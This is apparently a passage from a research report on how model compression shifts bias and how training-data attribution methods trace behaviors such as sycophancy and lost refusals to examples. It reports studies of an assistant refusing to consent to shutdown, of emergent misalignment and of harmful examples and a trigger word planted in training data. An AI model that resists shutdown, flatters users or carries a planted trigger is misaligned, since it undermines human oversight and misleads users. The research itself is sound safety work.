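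Other studies report that moderate quantization leaves fairness intact or improves it. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, found that 8-bit models were mostly about as biased as the originals, while 4-bit results were mixed and 3-bit results were generally worse. In one test, a Llama model predicted from personal details whether people had high incomes. The gap between how often it predicted a high income for men and for women was 6.1 points originally and 0.2 after 4-bit quantization with GPTQ, a common method. But 8-bit quantization with GPTQ, which changes the model much less, raised the gap to 13.8. The test had only 200 prompts and the researchers ran it once, so both figures are weak evidence.

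Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure bias. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that strong quantization seemed to reduce bias when they compared the probabilities models gave to stereotyped sentences and their opposites, but tended to increase it when they examined the models' written answers. They attribute the apparent reduction to the models becoming less certain about both kinds of sentence.

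### Common knowledge and rare knowledge

If compression always did the most harm on rare cases, a compressed language model should forget obscure facts first. In August 2026, Wu, Semenova and colleagues tested this in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, using 11 pruning and quantization methods on three models of 8 or 9 billion weights. They divided PopQA, a set of about 14,000 factual questions, into three equal groups by how often people view the Wikipedia page for each question's subject.

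For each group g, they calculated the share of its original accuracy that survives compression:

r_g = accuracy after compression / accuracy before compression.

Suppose a model correctly answers 50 percent of questions about popular subjects and 20 percent about obscure ones, and compression lowers these figures to 40 and 18 percent. The model is still more accurate on popular subjects, but it has kept only 80 percent of its original accuracy on them, compared with 90 percent on obscure ones.

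The real results followed this pattern. In 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting, knowledge of obscure subjects survived better than knowledge of popular ones. The differences were small for most 4-bit quantization and large for pruning. Removing half of the weights in a regular pattern left retention for obscure subjects 23 to 40 points above the model's overall retention. On a second set of questions, Head-to-Tail, knowledge of obscure subjects survived better in only 82 of the 105 combinations, and by smaller margins.

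Guessing may explain part of this result. "Politician" will sometimes be the right answer to a question about an obscure person's occupation, and a compressed model can guess it as well as the original can. The few correct answers about obscure subjects may include many such guesses. Still, the result shows that rarity in the data is not enough to predict what a compressed model will lose. Compression could still harm minorities, because rare facts are not the same as rare groups of people.

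Wu and colleagues also used WinoBias, which tests whether a model links pronouns to occupations according to gender stereotypes. Quantizing Llama to 3 bits with one method raised its preference for the stereotype by about 6 points in sentences with male pronouns and lowered it by about 4 in sentences with female pronouns, so the average barely changed. Removing 15 percent of the model's layers had a similar effect, with changes of about +7 and −9 points.

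The shifts for individual occupations were even larger. In one pruned Llama model, the preference for linking secretaries with women fell by 53 points, while the overall score fell by 2. This was the largest change among many occupations and settings, and its margin of error runs from 14 to 78 points, so the true effect may be much smaller.

The compression method can also affect which languages' scores fall most. Von Rad and colleagues found that after 4-bit quantization with GPTQ, a Llama model's score on an English exam stayed at 61.4 percent, while its score on a multilingual version fell from 56.0 to 49.3 percent. But when they removed half of the same model's weights with a pruning method called Wanda, the English score fell by 34 percent and the multilingual score by 27 percent.

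Hooker and colleagues' claim that compression consistently worsens the treatment of underrepresented groups is therefore too strong. The evidence supports only a narrower claim, that compression can shift errors from some people to others while average scores barely change. Such shifts refute the view that a model can only reflect its training data. The risk is greatest with 3-bit quantization and very heavy pruning, and much smaller with 8-bit quantization. To detect these shifts, a developer has to compare the original and compressed models' answers question by question and group by group.

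## How is a behavior traced to particular training examples?

Swapping one dataset for another can show that the data matter, but not which of a million examples caused a model to flatter its users. The most direct way to find out is leave-one-out retraining, which measures an example's influence as the difference in behavior between a model trained on all the data and one trained without that example.

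Testing n examples this way takes n + 1 training runs, or 162,771 runs for the 162,770 training photographs of CelebA. For a large language model, even a handful is too many, because one pretraining run costs millions of dollars (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*). One example's effect is also usually much smaller than the variation between random seeds, so each comparison would need several runs. Attribution methods estimate the effect instead.

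### Predicting the effect of a removal

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted an older technique from statistics, the influence function, which estimates how the trained weights would shift if one training example counted slightly more or less.

Let R(θ) be the average loss over the n training examples, and let θ̂ be the weights that minimize it. Give one example, z, an extra weight ε, so that training minimizes

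R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

Setting ε to −1/n cancels z's share of the average, which amounts to removing it. Let Δ be the resulting change in the weights. At the new minimum the slope is zero:

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.

The slope of R was also zero at the old minimum, so for a small Δ the first term is about HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, a matrix that records how sharply the average loss curves in every direction. Ignoring a term that contains both ε and Δ, which should be tiny, leaves

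Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Multiplying this by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the effect on that example. Removing z changes its loss by about

(1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

A training example has a large influence when the model still fits it badly, its gradient lies along the same line as the test example's, and moving the weights along that line barely raises the loss on the other training examples.

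Suppose a model fits a single number θ to the data 1, 2 and 9 by minimizing squared loss. It learns the mean, 4. At that point, the loss on the 9 has slope −2 × (9 − 4) = −10, and the average loss has curvature 2. The formula predicts that removing the 9 will change the mean by ⅓ × ½ × (−10), or about −1.67. But the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the true change is −2.5.

The error comes from the ignored term. Removing the 9 also removes its third of the curvature, which falls from 2 to 4/3, and using 4/3 in the formula gives exactly −2.5, the true change. For a mean, the prediction is always (n − 1)/n of the true change, so with 1,000 numbers it would be off by 0.1 percent.

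Predictions for groups can be much worse. The formula predicts that removing the 2 will raise the mean by 0.67. Adding this to the prediction for the 9 gives a fall of 1 if both are removed. The mean would actually fall by 3, because only the 1 would remain.

Neural networks violate the assumptions more seriously, since their loss can have many minima and developers often stop training before reaching any of them. Koh and Liang compared the predictions with the results of retraining. For a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits, trained on 55,000 images, the two matched closely. For a small neural network that had not finished training, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images. But that network had only 2,616 weights, and each retraining started from the weights already learned, which is an easier test than starting from scratch.

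A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store. For each test example, Koh and Liang approximate H⁻¹ times the example's gradient using a series of Hessian-vector products, which can be computed without building the full Hessian. They then multiply the result by each training example's gradient.

In one experiment, they used this method to find the source of an error that affected a whole group. They removed 20 of the 24 children under ten from a dataset of diabetic patients, then trained a model to predict which patients would return to the hospital. Three of the four remaining children had returned, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. The model's coefficients did not reveal the problem, because 14 of its 127 inputs had larger coefficients than the input that marked a patient as a child. But for one child the model misclassified,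 each of the four children in the training data was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

### Following the training run

TracIn, introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020), estimates an example's influence from the training steps that used it, rather than by imagining its removal. If the model takes a step of size η on example z, the loss on a test example z′ falls by about η ∇L(z) · ∇L(z′). This amount is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, so that learning one example also helps with the other. The influence of z on z′ is the sum of these amounts over every step that used z.

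Nobody records every step of a long run, but developers do save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. The practical version of TracIn calculates the score from k checkpoints with weights w₁ to w_k:

Σ ηᵢ ∇L(wᵢ, z) · ∇L(wᵢ, z′).

This method needs no Hessian, only one gradient per example at each checkpoint. It uses the checkpoints to approximate all the training steps between them, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says can make the estimates less accurate. The underlying theory also assumes that the model learns from one example at a time. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls this assumption unrealistic because training that way would be far too slow.

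The choice of checkpoints affects which mislabeled examples are found. Garima and colleagues mislabeled a tenth of a set of small photographs, then ranked all the photographs by each one's influence on its own loss, which tends to be high for mislabeled ones. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80 percent of the wrong labels, compared with less than half when influence functions were used for the ranking. An early checkpoint was better at exposing mislabeled deer and frogs, and a later one was better at exposing mislabeled trucks, probably because the network learned those classes at different times.

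TracIn and leave-one-out can disagree even when both are accurate. If the same false claim appears in two identical documents, removing one will probably change nothing, because the model can still learn the claim from the other. Leave-one-out therefore gives both documents a score near zero, whereas TracIn credits both. TracIn is better for finding where the model learned the claim, but leave-one-out is better for predicting the effect of deleting one document.

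### Projecting the gradients

If researchers have enough compute to retrain a model many times, they can measure the influence of training examples with a datamodel. They train thousands of models on random subsets of the data, then fit a linear formula that predicts a model's output on one test example based on which training examples were in its subset. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) designed *TRAK* to make similar predictions using only a handful of models.

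TRAK approximates the network's output as a linear function of its weights near their trained values. Under this approximation, the network behaves like logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with the examples' gradients as inputs. Statisticians already have a good formula for the influence of an example on logistic regression. Each gradient has as many entries as the network has weights, so TRAK first shortens it by multiplying it by a random matrix, which roughly preserves the products between gradients that the formula uses. It then averages the resulting influence scores over several models trained on random subsets of the training data and sets the smallest scores to zero.

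To check the scores, Park and colleagues trained models on 100 random halves of the data and compared the models' outputs with the scores' predictions. TRAK predicted the outputs about as well as datamodels did, with less than a hundredth of the compute, and better than TracIn and influence functions did. These tests used image classifiers and BERT, and training several extra models of those kinds takes little compute, unlike training extra large language models.

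### Searching a language model's training text

Grosse and colleagues made influence functions practical to compute for language models with up to 52 billion weights. Their main shortcut is to compress the description of the curvature. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian would have a trillion entries. Their method, EK-FAC, describes that part with about three million numbers. It also treats the layers as independent, and the team applied it to only one type of layer.

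The method still requires computing a gradient for every candidate text. Doing this for the whole pretraining collection would take as much computation as pretraining itself, for each behavior the researchers wanted to explain. They tried two ways to reduce the computation. The first examines only the 10,000 passages that share the most distinctive words with the behavior, so it misses passages that are related in meaning but worded differently. The second uses compressed gradients to search a larger unfiltered sample for many behaviors at once. Both search only a fraction of the text.

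One of the behaviors was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages only shared phrases with the refusal, such as a news report that a government had "no right to continue existing." For a model with 52 billion weights, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which a lonely ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. A passage's influence therefore seems to depend on the size of the model as well as on what the passage contains. Influence was spread over many passages, which suggests that typical behaviors do not come from memorizing a few of them.

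Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions are a poor match for retraining in neural networks. Their scores approximate the effect of a small adjustment to the finished model that improves its fit to a passage while keeping its weights and other outputs close to where they were. Such an adjustment cannot reproduce a large reorganization that the passage may have helped cause earlier in training. The refusal also came from a post-trained assistant, but the team traced influence only in pretrained models, so the scores do not measure what post-training contributed.

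Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. Their most basic objection is that a change in the weights need not correspond to a change in behavior, so even a perfect estimate of the weight change could be a poor guide to the change in behavior.

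### Comparing internal representations

A later paper from the same team, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), uses representations instead of weights. A representation is the list of numbers that a layer computes for each token. The paper's method, RepT, runs each training example through the model and stores two lists of numbers from one layer. The first is the representation of the prompt's last token, which summarizes the request. The second is the gradient at the first token of the response, which describes how the representation would have to change to make that response more likely. RepT joins the two lists and ranks training examples by how similar their joined lists are to that of the unwanted output.

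RepT takes one forward and one backward pass through the model for each example, and the lists it stores are far shorter than a gradient over all the weights. But it assumes that examples with similar representations are responsible for the behavior, and does not estimate the effect of removing them.

Li and colleagues tested it by mixing harmful examples into ordinary fine-tuning data. Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses to 0.53 percent of the test prompts after clean fine-tuning and to all of them after fine-tuning on the mixture, so the added examples as a group clearly caused the change. RepT then identified them almost perfectly. This is the share of each method's 100 top-ranked examples that the researchers had planted:

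| Model | Influence functions | LESS, the best older method | RepT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.6% | 42.5% | 99.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.8% | 55.6% | 98.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.5% | 45.3% | 100% |

The test favors a method based on resemblance, because the harmful examples are easy to distinguish from ordinary instructions and look like the harmful output they produce. It does not show how well RepT would do if the examples that caused a behavior looked nothing like it.

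All of these methods usually start from one particular bad output, so they may pick up its wording or topic instead of the trait that made it bad. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the output with a direction v in the model's representations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. They then calculate an influence function for the strength of the representation along v:

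∇(v · a_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where a_test is the representation of a test input. This is as expensive as an ordinary influence function, so they also simplify it in stages. Leaving out the Hessian, and then the dependence on the individual weights, leads to a method called projection difference. It measures how much further the training response lies along v than the response the model would have written itself. An even simpler method, the vector filter, skips the model's own response and measures only the training response. For 1,000 examples, the methods took:

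| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

The first two figures do not include the cost of preparing the inverse Hessian.

Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. They fine-tuned models on four datasets that were each half harmless and half bad, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, then filtered the data and trained again. Filtering with Concept Influence changed the misbehavior more than filtering with ordinary influence functions. The methods that need less compute did well when the bad examples resembled the misbehavior, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely when the bad examples were arithmetic mistakes and the misbehavior was expressing evil views.

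On three of the four datasets, the rankings from influence functions and Concept Influence correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45, so two auditors using different methods could blame quite different examples for the same trait. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that the effects of removing a document, changing its weight and replacing the whole data mixture must be estimated separately. A high score remains a prediction until someone removes the examples and retrains the model, as researchers have done with the OLMo models.

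### A planted cause

A high score may also come from something unrelated to the behavior. In October 2026, Nautiyal published BehaviorTrace, a test for attribution in reinforcement learning, where a model writes its own responses and learns from the rewards they receive. He planted a behavior with a known cause in a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The behavior was to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT." Ten written examples first gave the model a slight tendency to do this. The model then went through 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and during the first 200, half of its responses could earn a bonus reward for containing "QZXBT." An attribution method should trace the behavior to the responses that received the bonus. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, retraining without such responses reduced the behavior by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds,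 while removing the same number of random responses had no effect.

Nautiyal applied versions of TracIn and TRAK and a related method that compares only the directions of gradients. He also included a control that ranked the training steps by the size of their gradients and used no information about "frobnitz" or "QZXBT." This table shows the share of top-ranked responses that had received the bonus:

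| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attribution method | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| Gradient size alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

Gradient size alone did 4.2 to 4.5 times as well as chance, and better than every attribution method on two of the three seeds. This follows from the training algorithm, GRPO, which has the model write several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. If all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, their gradient is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The bonus made rewards differ, so steps with bonuses tended to have large gradients. Without this control, a researcher could have mistaken a method that finds steps where the model learned anything at all for one that finds steps where it learned this behavior.

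This part of the test could not separate individual responses, because all the responses in a step shared one gradient. Nautiyal therefore took a model from step 100 of each run, had it write new responses, and computed a gradient for each one. He then checked how often a method ranked a response containing "QZXBT" above another response to the same prompt that did not contain it. At first, simply ranking responses by how probable the model found them worked at least as well as any gradient method. By then the model produced "QZXBT" most of the time, so a response without it was unusual and improbable. After a correction for this, the results were:

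| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Gradient size | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

Judging by seed 0 alone, size is informative and direction is not, but seed 1 alone suggests the opposite. When the model from seed 1 wrote a new set of responses, the score for direction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is not clearly different from the chance score of 0.5.

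On all three seeds, the gradient for the "QZXBT" tokens alone did point in a similar direction to a target built from real responses containing the word. In a whole response, the many other tokens seem to drown out this signal, so attributing behavior to individual words may work better than to whole responses.

The experiment covers one small model, one training algorithm and one nonsense word, so it does not refute the good results for supervised fine-tuning. But those results would be more convincing if the researchers had reported similar controls and several seeds.

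### What the rankings leave out

Even a perfect attribution method could not settle the dispute between LeCun and Gebru, because it would only rank training examples against one another, without comparing the effect of the data with that of the model's design. Park and colleagues define the task with the learning algorithm fixed, so that a model's output depends only on which examples it was trained on. The other methods also keep it fixed in practice, because they take their gradients from one architecture and one loss.

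TracIn is the clearest example of a method that gives the data all of the credit, whatever the architecture and objective contributed. In its ideal form, the scores of all the training examples add up to exactly the amount by which training reduced the loss on the test example. Lewontin's warning about shares of variation applies here too.

In the earlier example with the numbers 1, 2 and 9, a model trained under squared loss learns the mean, which is 4. The 9 is the most influential example, and replacing it with 900 would move the answer to 301. Under absolute loss the model learns the median, which is 2, and the same replacement would change nothing. The influence of the 9 therefore depends on both the data and the loss. Someone who saw only the influence scores under squared loss could not tell that switching to absolute loss would halve the answer without removing any number.

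The BehaviorTrace experiment has the same ambiguity. An auditor who found the responses that received the bonus would have found where the model learned its odd habit. But the model learned the habit from those responses because the reward favored them, and this report defines the reward as the objective. The auditor could remove either the responses or the bonus, but would learn of only the first option from a ranking of responses.

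Park and colleagues note that training data cannot, by definition, explain differences between models trained on the same data with different random seeds. They average over several models to smooth out these differences, which makes the attribution scores more reliable but hides one effect of the training procedure.

*ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) offers a partial answer by using attribution to compare two ways of training on the same data. The researchers build datamodels for both, which give each test picture two lists of scores, one per method, showing how much that method relies on each training picture. They subtract from one list what it shares with the other, then search the remainders for groups of test pictures that depend on training pictures the other method hardly uses. A person looks at such a group and guesses what feature its pictures share. To test the guess,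 the researchers add that feature to other pictures and measure how models trained each way respond.

In one comparison, researchers trained networks to recognize animals with and without augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the pictures during training. Augmentation raised accuracy from 81 to 89 percent, but it also made the networks rely more on spider webs. Laying a faint web over a picture raised the augmented networks' confidence that it showed a spider by at least 11 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the others. The same webs were in both training sets, so the training procedure determined how much the networks used them.

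A second comparison, on the Waterbirds task, was between networks trained from scratch and pretrained networks. Adding a yellow patch to a picture made the networks trained from scratch up to 12 points more confident that it showed a landbird, but made the pretrained networks slightly less confident. Adding a human face had little effect on the networks trained from scratch and raised the pretrained networks' confidence by up to 4 points. Pretraining removed one misleading shortcut and introduced another. Because pretraining adds data, the difference is not purely due to design.

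The most tightly controlled comparison changed only the learning rate and batch size. A small pattern of rectangles raised confidence in "truck" by 7 points in networks trained with a low learning rate and large batches, and by 2 points in the others.

ModelDiff can find such differences even among pictures that both kinds of network classify identically, so it can reveal effects of design that comparing predictions would miss. But it needs many trained models, and none of the three comparisons changed the architecture or the loss. It also measures only the effect of the training method. To compare that with the effect of the data, a researcher would have to change the data as well, as in the hospital example.

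## Does removing the traced examples remove the behavior?

The OLMo language models are well suited to testing attribution scores by retraining because the Allen Institute for AI publishes their training data and their weights from several stages of training. Two studies from 2026 ran such tests on these models, and their results seem to conflict. Removing the traced examples eliminated most of the behavior in one study, but in the other it usually had no more effect than removing examples at random.

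### Harmful requests with a word limit

After pretraining, OLMo 2 7B goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example responses, and then direct preference optimization (DPO). Each DPO example has a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected response, and training makes the accepted response more probable relative to the rejected one.

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) describe a side effect of the DPO stage. Both before and after DPO, the model always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When they added "(no more than 50 words)" to the request, the model still always refused before DPO, but complied in 95 percent of attempts afterward.

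To trace this change, they collected 150 prompts on which the model complied only after DPO, and only when the request included a formatting instruction. For each prompt, they ran the old refusal and the new harmful response through the SFT model, averaged its internal representations over each response, and subtracted the refusal's average from the harmful response's. The mean of these 150 differences is a direction in the model's representations, which they call a probe. They then subtracted the rejected response's representation from the accepted one's in the same way for each training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences aligned with the probe.

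The top-ranked pairs look like plausible causes. In one, the prompt asks for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, the accepted response is the poem, and the rejected response is a refusal. The pattern reverses at the bottom of the ranking, where one accepted response declines to write a sarcastic review of a children's TV show.

Xiao and Aranguri then removed the top 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs, about 8 percent, and repeated DPO. On 120 prompts from real conversations, harmful responses fell by 63 percent. They also ranked the pairs with a gradient method adapted from LESS and with a judge model, GPT-5-mini, which compared the toxicity of the two responses in each pair. Both did better than the probe when the researchers removed the fewest pairs, but the probe did best at 30,000. The probe also cost less, about $30 once built, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for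 the judge.

This is good evidence that particular examples caused much of the behavior, though more than a third of it remained. The examples were bad because of their labels, which came from an automated process. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric, and the highest-graded answer became the accepted response. If the grading gave too little credit for refusing, it would have produced thousands of badly labeled pairs without anyone intending it.

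The largest reduction, 84 percent, came from dropping every pair that included a response from any of four source models. The researchers chose these four because unusually many of their accepted responses ranked near the top. Dropping them removes a lot of data, about 37 percent of the pairs if all 20 models contributed equally. The ranking methods each produced a different set of four, so the result doesn't firmly identify the models at fault.

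### Swapping labels

When Xiao and Aranguri kept the 30,000 pairs but swapped the accepted and rejected responses, the behavior fell by 78 percent, and the model's score on a mathematics test dropped slightly. They take this as a sign that the pairs were systematically mislabeled. But swapping a pair removes the original preference from the training data and also trains the model on the opposite one, so it could suppress a behavior that the original labels had not caused.

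An experiment by Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, shows how much difference the second part can make. They used influence functions to find the SFT examples that should most strengthen a model's refusal of harmful requests. They then either deleted these examples or kept the prompts and replaced the responses with ones that discourage refusal, and did the same to examples chosen at random. The unchanged model, OLMo 2 7B, scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a test in which a higher score means safer responses to harmful requests. These are the scores after each change:

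| | Traced examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Responses rewritten | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the traced examples lowered the score no more than deleting random ones, but rewriting them halved it. Rewriting random examples also lowered the score far more than deleting random examples did. This means much of the effect must come from what the model learns from the new responses. The results were similar in tests of whether four models admit that a question has no known answer. Rewriting examples consistently changed this behavior, while deleting them had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction.

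Changing labels can therefore repair the behavior better than deleting examples does, but give weaker evidence about the cause. For the OLMo 2 behavior, the 63 percent reduction from deletion is better evidence of what the original pairs had taught than the 78 percent reduction from swapping.

### Habits that survive filtering

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) studied SFT in a newer model, OLMo 3 7B. To reduce the compute needed for retraining, they started from the weights saved just before SFT and trained only a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the network. They used 25,000 examples, about 1 percent of the original SFT data.

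They chose seven behaviors that distinguished the fine-tuned model from the earlier one:

- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal
- favoring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else.

For each behavior, they ranked the examples with influence functions, a probe, changes in the model's representations, and a judge model that read every example. They then removed the top 10 or 25 percent and retrained the model.

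For most of the behaviors, removing the traced examples worked no better than removing the same number at random. Removing the 10 percent of examples ranked highest for telling users that their feelings are valid did not make the model less likely to do so, even though only about 0.2 percent of the examples combine "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern." Filtering with the probe did seem to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but that retrained model had largely failed to become an assistant and scored like the earlier model on every other behavior too.

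Rosser and Lee also deleted every pair of asterisks that marks bold type in the training data, but the share of answers with bold type did not fall. When they trained only on coding problems, the model still picked up most of the behaviors, including the political lean and the habit of presenting both sides, although it used bold type and validated feelings less often.

Refusal was the exception. Removing the traced examples reduced it, and training on coding problems alone did not increase it. Adding the top-ranked quarter of examples to the coding problems brought refusals back. Both removing and adding these examples had the expected effect, which is stronger evidence than either test alone.

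The two studies therefore conflict less than they first appear to, because Xiao and Aranguri traced a loss of refusal. Refusals are distinctive responses to distinctive requests, so the examples that teach or discourage them are fairly easy to separate from the rest. Memorization of training text also has a concentrated cause. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the 10 percent of texts most likely to be memorized cut memorization by 41 to 50 percent, while removing a random 10 percent changed it by 7 percent or less.

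### Could the tracing methods have failed?

If the rankings were simply poor, filtering would fail even when a few examples were responsible. Rosser and Lee checked this with a positive control, a test in which they already knew the cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.72 percent of the time. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove:

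| Method | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| Influence functions | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Changes in representations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Judge model | 5,837 | 0% |

The judge and the probe can find a concentrated cause. But the control was easier than the main experiment, because risky financial advice stands out from ordinary conversation and made up half of the data. The methods might still miss a small set of examples that cause a behavior without displaying it.

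Influence functions removed more bad examples than the method based on representations, but left about twice as much misalignment. Some bad examples may therefore matter more than others. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues tested this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) by fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, with 12 training runs for each condition. After training on the full set, about 45 percent of the model's answers were misaligned. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered this to about 40 percent, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent. Removing a random fifth hardly changed the rate.

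The examples were also highly redundant. Training on a random 5 percent of them, or 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all 5,900. A filter that caught nine bad examples in ten would leave about 590, twice as many as in that 5 percent sample. Harmless examples may make filtering easier by diluting the bad ones. In Rosser and Lee's mixture, misalignment fell to 2.65 percent even though the probe left 1,417 bad examples in the data.

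Paulo and colleagues also found that models rank the examples differently. For bad advice about cars, the correlation between two models' rankings was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and educational advice, it was sometimes negative. Rankings from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so chance explains only part of the disagreement. Filtering OLMo's data by another model's ranking generally had less effect on misalignment than filtering by its own. The harm an example does therefore depends partly on the model that learns from it. The models differ in architecture and earlier training data, so the experiment doesn't show which is responsible.

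### Spread through the data, or already there?

Rosser and Lee suggest two reasons why filtering failed for most behaviors. Every example, even a coding problem, may push the model slightly toward the behavior, so no small part of the data matters much. Or the model may already have had these habits before SFT, and SFT only brought them out by making it act consistently as an assistant.

The coding experiment fits both explanations. To tell them apart, the researchers tried to bring out the behaviors without any SFT. They started the earlier model's reasoning with "Okay," a common opening in its own reasoning. This moved most of the behaviors closer to their post-SFT levels, and some reached them. The earlier model never saw the SFT examples, so they can't have taught it the habits that this one word brings out. For these habits, the second explanation is more convincing.

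It works less well for bold type, validating feelings and refusal, which remained less common in the earlier model. Refusal did not increase at all. SFT seems to have taught the model both to refuse and to validate feelings, yet filtering reduced only refusal. Validating feelings may have survived because the signal for it was spread across many examples. Preference training provides similar evidence. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) used Xiao and Aranguri's method on OLMo 3's tendency to give in to users, and removing 60,000 pairs did not reduce that tendency.

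The small scale of Rosser and Lee's experiment limits what it shows about ordinary SFT. An adapter trained on 1 percent of the data has little opportunity to learn new habits, so its behavior may depend more on habits the model already had than it would after full training. Their model also gave usable assistant-like answers only 49 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the published OLMo 3 and 14.5 percent for the model before SFT. A low score for a behavior may therefore mean only that the model failed to act as an assistant. Removing any large part of the data could cause that failure, which makes the effect of targeted removal harder to distinguish from that of random removal.

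Even if the results hold at full scale, the data could still be the cause. OLMo 3 may have picked up the habits before SFT, when it trained on 100 billion tokens that included instructions and worked reasoning. The results do count against the narrower claim that each bad output comes from a few bad examples in the latest training set. Neither study changed the objective or the architecture, so neither shows how much those contributed.

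### Reading the data before training

Xiao and Aranguri, like Rosser and Lee, traced behaviors that a trained model already showed. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead tried to predict, before training, what a preference dataset would teach a model. They used Dolci, a set of about 260,000 pairs from the OLMo 3 project.

The method uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal representation into many features, some of which correspond to recognizable concepts. The simplest version scores each feature on each pair of responses: +1 if the feature is active only in the accepted response, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. If bold type appeared only in the accepted response in 40 of 100 pairs, and only in the rejected response in 10, its average score would be 0.3. Training on those pairs should make bold type more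 common. The full method groups related features and compares each group's score in one part of the dataset with its score in the rest.

The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the pairs and measured how its responses changed. Predictions for features across the dataset explained 90 percent of the variation in those changes (R² = 0.9). Predictions for behavior on particular kinds of prompts explained 58 percent, perhaps because many of these kinds made up only about 0.1 percent of the data. The test was favorable because the prompts came from Dolci and the researchers used the same features for both prediction and measurement. Goodfire, the company behind the work, is also building the method into a commercial product.

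Some of the predictions would be hard to guess. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes pairs in which the accepted response complies with a harmful request because the prompt presents it as fiction. After training on Dolci, models did become more likely to comply with harmful requests. The method also identified pairs that taught the model to include links, almost always invented, in responses on sensitive topics, and to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics.

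Researchers could not always prevent a behavior they had predicted. Bhalla and colleagues reduced bold type and other formatting to roughly the level before DPO by leaving out the tokens most closely associated with it. They were reversing an increase that DPO had just caused, whereas Rosser and Lee were trying to remove a habit that the model may partly have had before SFT, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

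For harmful requests, the most consistent fix across four models was to change the objective by adjusting the reward to favor refusal where appropriate. The researchers had less success with behaviors tied to particular prompts. They tried to reduce four such behaviors, including the praise for nonsensical physics, but only the invented links showed a statistically reliable drop. In another case, they removed the preference pairs that taught the model to write a questionable kind of fan fiction, but DPO still made such stories more common. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data.

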